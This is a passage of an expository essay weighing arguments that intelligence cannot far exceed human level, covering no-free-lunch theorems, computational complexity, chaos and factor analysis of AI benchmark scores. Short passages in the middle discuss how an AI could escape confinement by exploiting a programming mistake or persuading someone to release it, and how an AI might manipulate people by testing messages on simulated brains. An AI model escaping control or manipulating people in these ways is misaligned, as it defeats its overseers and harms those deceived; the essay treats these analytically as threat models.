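The narrow predictor does best only on the coin it was built for, and by only about five bits. Laplace's rule does worse than 50-50 guessing on the fair coin, but by only five bits in a thousand. A person does much better than either on the repeating pattern, because they notice it and can describe the whole sequence in a few words.

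Solomonoff induction is at the top of Yudkowsky's ladder. This theoretical method considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, but it would be more general than a person. The ladder is informal and depends on the kinds of pattern that our universe tends to produce. The theorem gives no reason to think that we couldn't build something between a person and Solomonoff induction on this ladder.

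In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks readers to imagine an AI that writes brilliant, original scientific papers in every field every few minutes, day and night. Then he speeds it up a thousandfold and lets it summon unlimited copies of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. Byrnes argues that all of this is compatible with the theorem, because planning and inventing in the real world are nothing like guessing a randomly generated function. His example shows that anyone who thinks we can't build such a machine needs an argument other than the theorem, though it doesn't show that we can build one.

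Worst-case reasoning is also a poor guide to which machines are better. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, cites the researcher David Dalrymple's observation that if we judge algorithms by their worst case, the trivial method of trying every possible answer in turn is already optimal. To find out which of two algorithms is better in practice, we have to say which problems are likely.

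### Whether real problems have a common structure

The replies so far assume that real-world problems have enough in common for one learner to do well on many of them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested this assumption, using Kolmogorov complexity to measure structure.

A million zeros have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the shortest program that prints them is only a line long. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and at most one in about 500,000 by twenty or more. If every dataset were equally likely, a dataset would almost certainly be noise, with no pattern to learn.

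Goldblum and colleagues showed that the labels in real datasets are far from random. A trained classifier gives each possible label a probability, and we can use those probabilities to write the correct labels in a compact code, as with the coin flips. The total length has to include the classifier, since nobody can decode the labels without it. The researchers measured this total for several tables of data and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. For the photographs and most of the tables, it was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. Random labels would have had almost no chance of compressing that well.

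They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take n data points and give each a random label from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

CE(p) is the classifier's cross-entropy, an average penalty for giving the correct labels low probabilities. Blind guessing among C classes scores ln C. K(p) is the classifier's complexity in bits, and c is a small constant. How much the classifier can beat blind guessing is therefore limited by its complexity divided by the number of data points. With two classes, a classifier with a complexity of 100,000 bits can reduce the penalty by at most about a tenth on a million data points, and by about a thousandth on a hundred million. Wolpert's theorem is about unseen cases, but this one shows that when labels are random, no compact model can fit even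 the cases it has seen.

Goldblum and colleagues next tested the common belief that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it. Convolutional networks were designed for images and have built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers took tables of data on, for example, which adverts people click on and which flights are late, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on the resulting images. The networks performed well even though neighbouring pixels in these images had no special connection.

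To explain why, they used a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

R is the error rate on new data, R̂ is the error rate on the training data, K is the compressed model's length in bits, and n is the number of training examples. For example, if a network compresses to 2,000 bits and has 100,000 training examples, there is at most a 1% chance that its error on new data is more than about 8 percentage points above its training error. The bounds for the real networks were close to the errors Goldblum and colleagues measured. They concluded that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the networks' success on this unfamiliar kind of data.

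They found the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula for it. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave higher probabilities to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

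Some of this preference for simple sequences exists before any training. Goldblum and colleagues set the parameters of GPT-2, an earlier model, at random and had it produce sequences of ten symbols. It was far more likely to produce simple, repetitive sequences than complicated ones, and the trained model had an even stronger preference for simple ones. The untrained networks must still guess the next symbol correctly exactly half the time, averaged over all possible sequences of ten symbols, but they do better than that on simple sequences.

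Goldblum and colleagues also argued that the theorems allow a program, rather than a human expert, to match the method to the problem. They calculated that if a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picked the best one, there would be a better than 99% chance that the chosen model's error on new data from the same source would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test.

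### What these experiments cannot show

These results are good evidence against the claim that every problem needs its own specialised learner, but they don't show that one learner can match the best specialist. A convolutional network that predicts flight delays well may still do worse than a method designed for tables. None of the experiments compared a model with people, so they provide no evidence about how far above human ability a general learner could get.

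The datasets are also not a random sample of the world's problems. People tend to collect and share data when they expect to find a pattern in it. This bias matters less than it may seem, because the dispute is about tasks that people care about. But some of those tasks, such as predicting share prices, may have much less structure than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Finding a short program that produces some data proves that the data's complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is high. For the language models, Goldblum and colleagues could measure complexity exactly only by using tiny languages of arithmetic formulas and repeated patterns. A model's preference for simple sequences in these languages may not extend to more complicated regularities, such as those in biology.

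They also say that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms that would work well. Ebtekar and colleagues, writing two years later, think that models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering are moving closer to general-purpose computation.

### The assumption that every learner needs

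Wolpert doesn't think that appeals to simplicity refute his theorems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he says that they were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. He used equal odds as a tool for finding out what a learner must assume. Someone who says that short programs are more likely to be true has made an assumption, so it is no surprise that some algorithms then do better than others. Another version of the theorem averages over every possible way of setting the odds, and again no algorithm does better than the others.

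Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to learning from experience which assumptions work, because that is itself a learning problem. We can't infer what the next problem will be like from past ones unless we already assume that it will resemble them. Their example is a model of evolution in which every creature carries a fixed function and dies if the function gives a wrong answer. If the first generation contains all possible functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days of testing do no better than chance on the fourth.

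For this reason they aren't satisfied with Goldblum and colleagues' explanation, though they don't dispute the results. They ask what low complexity is relative to, since any pattern looks simple in a language designed to describe it. Suppose we are working with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, wrapping round like a clock, and we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which makes f(0) = 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the data just as well and makes f(0) = 9, so our preference for the first formula comes from a bias we bring to the problem.

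They propose favouring predictors that are easy to reach from the information we already have. They consider a form of Solomonoff induction that can look up everything we know, and prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code already contains extra information about the answers. This doesn't guarantee good predictions, but it means no realistic alternative would be much better. Like ordinary Solomonoff induction, the method would need unlimited computation.

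Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the theorems treat learning algorithms too much as if they worked from data alone. They argue that many standard algorithms depend on a model of the problem, and that we should judge them relative to that model.

All of these researchers agree that a learner needs assumptions about its world. People need them as much as machines do. Evolution gave us ours, and they work well enough for us to have built cities and vaccines. The theorem doesn't prevent a machine from having the same assumptions, or better ones, and using them with more memory and data than we have.

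Critics can still say that any machine will do worse than chance on some problems, and that an opponent might deliberately set one of them. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence, some sequence makes it wrong every time, because each symbol can be chosen to differ from the program's prediction. But an opponent needs to know the machine's predictions to build this sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues note that computing the sequence takes about as long as running the predictor, so a person trying to defeat a superhuman machine this way would need a copy of the machine.

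## Limits from computational complexity and chaos

Some critics argue that the difficulty of real problems limits what greater intelligence can achieve. Certain problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a vastly more powerful machine could solve only slightly larger ones. Chaos limits forecasts of systems such as the weather in a similar way. If most important problems were like this, a superintelligence would gain little from its extra intelligence.

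### What a thousand times more computing buys

Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If the only known way to find the switch settings that make a machine work is to try every combination, each extra switch doubles the work. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. If the work instead grew with the square of the number of switches, the faster computer could handle about 32 times as many, because 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000.

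The table starts with a computer that can just manage a problem of size 100.

| How the work grows | Size now | With 1,000 times more computing | With 1,000,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| With the square of size | 100 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| With the cube of size | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Doubles with each extra variable | 100 | 110 | 120 |

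Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. No known method efficiently solves every case of even one NP-hard problem, and such a method would yield efficient methods for a huge number of other problems. Nearly all experts think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used computational complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chemists have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then, but the simulations are still hard because the work grows so fast with the size of the molecule. Naam suggested that designing a mind might be similar. If the difficulty grew with the square of the new mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it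 could design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, rejects this kind of argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He first fills in the steps that it needs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are computationally hard.
2. Anyone can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others can.
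4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

### Why hard problems can still favour a better solver

Branwen thinks each of these steps is questionable or false. The problem with the first is that "hard" in complexity theory usually describes finding an exact answer in the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard because of a few very difficult examples that seldom come up. People have found the shortest possible route for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, although trying every route would be infeasible. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

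People can also change a problem to make it easier for a machine. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human at finding its way around, but the warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

Complexity theory also leaves out how fast a particular solver works, and solvers differ enormously. A person who checks one combination of switches per second could try every setting of 16 switches in a day, while a computer that checks a trillion per second could try every setting of 56. Returns diminish just as steeply for both, but the computer is still far ahead. People have computers too, so in practice the contest would be between people and AIs that both have computers, and whoever had better shortcuts would win. Branwen quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave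 us.

Small advantages can also add up to decide a contest. In 2016, the chess engine Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882. Under the standard rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Even a player with a 55% chance of winning each game would win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time.

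This reply works best where people compete. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% can take a rival's customers, but a 1% better forecast of next month's rain is only a small improvement. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether AIs would compete with us, as they would in the scenarios that worry Ngo.

A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human has about 86 billion, 113 times as many. Branwen thinks the returns to extra neurons kept diminishing as brains grew, yet humans, unlike cats, went to the Moon and control which other species survive. Diminishing returns don't prevent a large difference in power as long as extra neurons still bring some return.

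In response to Naam's 70% figure, Branwen points out that an AI could produce a successor exactly as intelligent as itself by copying its own software. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computing, whereas a capable AI could get more. Even if improvement stopped, it might stop well above the human level. Naam's argument is better evidence against an endless intelligence explosion, but Branwen says the people who predicted an explosion did not require it to be endless.

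### Replacing "intelligence" with "hardness"

Keith Adams, who helped start the AI research lab FAIR in 2013, argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to "intelligence" in a way that lets us prove theorems about what it can do. "Hard" does have a precise meaning, and a hard problem is hard for every solver, however clever. He thinks anybody who proposes extreme measures against AI, such as banning research, should first offer a formal theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

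Adams finds computational hardness reassuring. Cryptographers protect messages by forcing an attacker to solve a hard problem, and he suggests we could confine AIs the same way. Even if we don't, he expects AIs to run into hard problems everywhere, as we do.

Encryption is the strongest example for this objection. A common kind of key has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and one a thousand times faster would still need about ten billion. If there is no shortcut, no amount of intelligence would make it practical to find the key.

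Attackers rarely break encryption by guessing keys. Branwen lists methods used by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed, including intercepting computers in the mail to plant bugs in them, tapping the cables between data centres, and stealing keys. An AI in a mathematically perfect box could likewise look for a programming mistake or persuade somebody to let it out. Adams doesn't claim to have a finished scheme for using cryptography to make AI safe.

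He also overstates how informal "intelligence" has to be. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence mathematically and prove results about it, although their measure can't be computed. More importantly, hardness can't replace intelligence in this debate because it is a property of problems, and whether AIs could outcompete us depends on how the solvers compare. The travelling salesman problem, for example, has the same computational complexity whether a chimpanzee or a logistics company tries to solve it.

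### Forecasts of chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely makes the initial error 1,000 times smaller, and the error takes about ten doublings to grow back. The forecast therefore stays useful for about 20 days longer. In general, if errors double every T days, measuring k times more precisely buys

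T × log₂(k) days

In a simplified model, measuring the weather a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only 40 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual storms grow faster.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) drew on chaos theory to question the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform us at almost everything. They report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments would help a little, but no instrument is perfectly precise, and chaos eventually magnifies even atomic-scale uncertainty.

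Heninger (2023) worked out an example with a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the disks are L = 5 centimetres apart. A ball that strikes a disk slightly off target bounces off at a slightly wrong angle, and the error widens on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least

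2L / R = 5

An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. With a launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast would fail after about six bounces, so making the launcher 10,000 times more accurate would only about double the number of bounces that could be predicted. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position and speed more precisely than that.

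Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos leaves some things predictable. No one can predict the exact weather in London on a particular day next year, but the average temperature for the month can be predicted, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that we have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

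Nobody could be good at pinball by forecasting bounces alone. Heninger explains that professionals do well by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. He takes this as a sign that chaos sets an upper limit on skill.

Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the LessWrong copy of his essay, drew the opposite conclusion. One cited Branwen's observation that the best players can keep going for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. If so, players can reach very high scores even though they can't predict the ball's path far ahead.

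Control takes much less precision than prediction because the controller can keep correcting errors. Suppose the error grows fivefold at each bounce, and a device can nudge the ball between bounces. To keep the error below 1 centimetre, the device only has to bring it back under 2 millimetres each time. One commenter gives the example of a fusion reactor, where fast control systems hold extremely chaotic superheated gas in place without much intelligence. The commenter argues that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another, so an agent that reacts very quickly needs less foresight.

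This is a good reply, provided the controller stays in contact with the system. A plan that relies on one remark today setting off a chain of events that leads to a particular person's decision next year won't work, because nobody can predict the steps in between. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such stories ridiculous. But the worry about AI doesn't depend on them, since an AI that could act every day wouldn't need such a plan.

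Human brains may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that, where neurons behave chaotically, errors in a simulation of them typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. Even a near-perfect simulation of your brain might therefore soon stop matching what you do. This would make it harder for an AI to manipulate you by testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending you the one that worked. AI Impacts thinks the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, but says it had not yet checked this against the most effective brainwashing by humans.

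A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that people manipulate each other all the time without being superintelligent. Confidence tricksters rely on predictable habits and weaknesses that many people share, not on simulating anyone's neurons. Chaos would thus rule out persuasion that depends on such simulation, but not the common methods.

### Whether learning human-like behaviour is intractable

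Some people also use complexity theory to argue about the difficulty of building AI, rather than the limits of a finished one. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind.

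They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what humans did in them. She wants a program that behaves like a person. The formal version of her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, sets a maximum length K for the program and asks for a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a human might show in s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random guess looks human. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, a guess succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat 1% by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as the length n of the description of the situation grows, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success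 doesn't become negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues say that even this very low standard is out of reach.

Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable. The input is a set of bit strings with yes-or-no labels, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, efficient program gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to determine which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, she could run it on these strings. If it returned a program that did noticeably better than a coin flip, the first case would hold. Otherwise, the second almost certainly would. Her method would therefore solve a problem that we believe nobody can solve efficiently, so it can't exist if that belief is correct.

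### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a gap in this proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol D for two different things. In their description of the problem, D is the source of examples of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any source of examples that a computer could generate efficiently. That includes the source of the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour.

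The proof requires Dr. Ingenia's method to learn from every possible source, which is far harder than imitating people. A method might learn from human behaviour and still fail on other sources. Without this requirement, the theorem shows only that some patterns, such as the scrambled output of a cryptographic function, are too hard to learn from examples, and computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

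Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human-like AI" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine could feasibly learn to label them. But neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling dark pictures from light ones.

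Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is much more varied than photographs, and perhaps almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that it is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people seldom produce strings of words with no grammar. People can also carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, but this doesn't help van Rooij and colleagues' argument much. If the training examples include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, we should expect learning to fail and can conclude little about AI from the failure.

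Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language research, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy argues that real learning systems do have such assumptions. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the objection's force depends on whether those assumptions suit the world.

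Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like behaviour efficiently, and proving that would also require a precise description of what humans do. His objection still removes the support for the impossibility claim. Even a repaired theorem would cover only human-like AI, and a machine doesn't need to be human-like to outperform us.

### Landgrebe and Smith on minds as complex systems

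In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can get an adequate mathematical model of it, because computers run algorithms and algorithms carry out mathematical models. They think nobody can get such a model of the human mind. Their argument does not depend on how long a computation takes. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the argument against its critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

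Their main technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average across many individuals at one moment. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal odds. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about half of one percent of her starting wealth, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about 130 times the starting amount.

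Landgrebe and Smith say that human minds and their surroundings are more thoroughly non-ergodic, with no stable pattern that a sample could capture. Machine learning assumes that the future will resemble the training data. If the data keep changing in kind, a model that does well in training may not do well later.

One common reply is that the brain is a physical object, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Proponents of this objection agree that the mind is physical, but they argue that a simulation would need the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of everything around them, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of one brain.

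Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will simulate a particular brain particle by particle. But engineers don't need to model a mind to match what it does. IBM beat Kasparov at chess without modeling his brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that large language models are useful partial models of language. To show that machines can't reach the human level, they would need to show that every partial model must fall short of it. An absence of guarantees doesn't show that, since people have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past either.

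Landgrebe and Smith's argument also applies too broadly. They say that all organisms and all of inanimate nature produce behaviour that mathematics cannot capture, yet meteorologists use mathematics to forecast tomorrow's weather quite well. Partial models of non-ergodic systems can evidently be good enough to act on.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, because almost any long message to a chatbot is new, and chatbots often answer sensibly. If they mean a deeper sort of novelty, they need to say how we would recognise it. They also criticise benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, partly because test questions leak into the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a leading programming test,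 after finding flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited and signs that models had seen some of the answers. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't prove that AI lacks an ability, and that models still have some success, though with lower scores, on tests designed to prevent leaks.

### Limits on every agent and limits near human ability

A limit that applies to both humans and AI prevents AI from exceeding humans only if humans are already close to it. The speed of light limits runners and cars, for example, but cars are still faster than runners.

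AI Impacts compares how far a superintelligence could surpass humans at three games. Almost any adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. A pinball's bounces are so hard to predict that a superintelligence would soon be guessing too. In chess, perfect play is far above the best humans, and machines already play better than them, though not perfectly.

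People who cite complexity or chaos usually show that a limit exists, but not how far it is above human ability. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that its opening treated these questions as one. For instance, the tireless AI scientist that Byrnes imagined couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would be far more capable than we are.

Heninger and Johnson themselves say that many tasks undoubtedly have ample headroom, meaning a large gap between the best human performance and the best possible. AI Impacts applies this to an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who suggested that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence because intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails. AI Impacts agrees that chaos makes extra intelligence less useful, but thinks Barak and Edelman's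 conclusion is unlikely to be true because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

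## What factor analysis shows about a single general ability

Critics who stress that intelligence has many dimensions sometimes also claim that these dimensions have little to do with one another. If abilities varied independently, a person who was good at one would be no more likely than anyone else to be good at another. Psychologists have used factor analysis to test this in people for more than a century, and since 2023 several researchers have applied the same method to AI models.

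### How a general factor comes out of test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. He proposed that a single hidden variable, g, lay behind all the scores. Later researchers found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures, as David Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

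Suppose a thousand people take three tests, and their scores have the correlations below. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise in exact step, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise together.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis asks whether one hidden variable could account for all three correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden variable. If nothing else links the tests, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings, so we can work backwards:

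(vocabulary loading)² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.8, and the same step gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. These shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. The rest of the variation comes from skills particular to one test and from luck on the day.

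Three tests can't show that one factor is enough, because three loadings can nearly always fit three correlations. A fourth test makes the one-factor model easier to refute, since four loadings must fit six correlations. If spelling had a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. If it correlated at 0.65 with vocabulary instead, we would need a second factor, perhaps verbal ability.

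Some researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. For the correlations above, the first component captures 66% of the variation, compared with 50% in the factor analysis, because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

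### Whether g is a real capacity

According to Krakauer, the first principal component of people's test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. Psychologists place broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge, below general ability, or g, and narrower skills below those. The g scores from different teams' sets of tests correlate above 0.95. These scores also predict job performance, education and health.

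Factor analysis does not show what g is. Some psychologists think it is a real feature of the brain, such as how fast or efficiently it processes information. Others, beginning with Godfrey Thomson in 1916, think g could appear without any such feature, because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes.

A made-up example shows how Thomson could be right. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 25 of their 50 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis will then find one factor that accounts for about half the variation, although nothing in this mind corresponds to g.

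Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern of abilities going together, from psychological g, the idea that a single capacity causes that pattern. Almost everyone accepts psychometric g. Psychological g is still disputed, but a critic who denies that abilities go together has to explain away the statistical pattern.

### The same method applied to AI models

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this first. Kearns (2025) reviewed both studies and ran a larger analysis in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Krakauer's study followed in 2026. That year, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also published a smaller analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*,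 which is mainly about a new benchmark called NeuroCognition.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 language tasks | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the variation that the factors explain |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | One broad factor with 66% of all variation, and a narrower one |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 text puzzles and reasoning tasks | One factor with 72% of the variation that the factors explain, or three sizeable factors if the scores are rescaled |
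| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | First component with 90% of all variation |

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but these are weak evidence against a general one. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, much as broad human abilities correlate under g. Their analysis also covered only 29 models and fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies research on rating what test questions demand, attributes the conflict between the first two studies to unmet conditions, such as the need for a wide enough range of tests.

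Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmarks into the categories psychologists use for human abilities, but the categories did not fit. A factor common to every benchmark fitted much better. They suggested that this factor was closer to achievement, meaning what a model has learned, than to the ability to reason about new problems.

Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed ten benchmarks that had been run on more than 100 models. They found one factor, and each benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They concluded that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

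### What larger training runs do to the results

Part of this general factor exists because developers keep training larger models on more data, and the larger models score higher on almost everything. Adults taking an IQ test don't differ in any equivalent way.

Pooling models from different generations can by itself produce a general factor. Suppose one generation's scores on each of five tests have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated. The next generation is the same but averages 20 points higher on every test. If we pool equal numbers from each, every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, and the first component accounts for 84% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that this affects its own data, because models from years apart differ on almost any task.

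Two researchers have tried to remove the effect. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model scored above or below it. All ten correlations between his five benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the values that training sets inside a model, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Time and size therefore explain only part of the pattern. Neither adjustment is complete, since two models of the same size and age can still differ in training quality, which might also affect all their scores.

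Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for a model's size. His own results don't quite support this. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. When he added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for slower progress near the top, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. But he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he rescaled the scores and left size out, so the rescaling seems to have caused it. His method also allows the three factors to correlate, so something general could still link them.

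Even if model size explained the whole factor, that would give critics of general intelligence little support. Kearns's tasks include detecting sarcasm, reading tables and keeping track of objects as people swap them. If adding parameters improves all of these, they have something in common, at least in how machines learn them.

### What fell in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*

The decline in general ability that Krakauer reports among AI models is much smaller than the disappearance his title suggests. He divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis within each. For seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. For seven models from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77%. He thinks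 the share fell because companies started to specialize their models in different ways.

That may be right, but the comparison has other possible explanations. The earlier period is about twice as long, and its models range from Llama 2, the weakest of the 19, to much stronger ones such as GPT-4. When the models in a group are closer together in overall ability, their scores correlate less, even if how they work hasn't changed. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for the best models to outscore the others. Seven models in each group are too few to tell which explanation is right.

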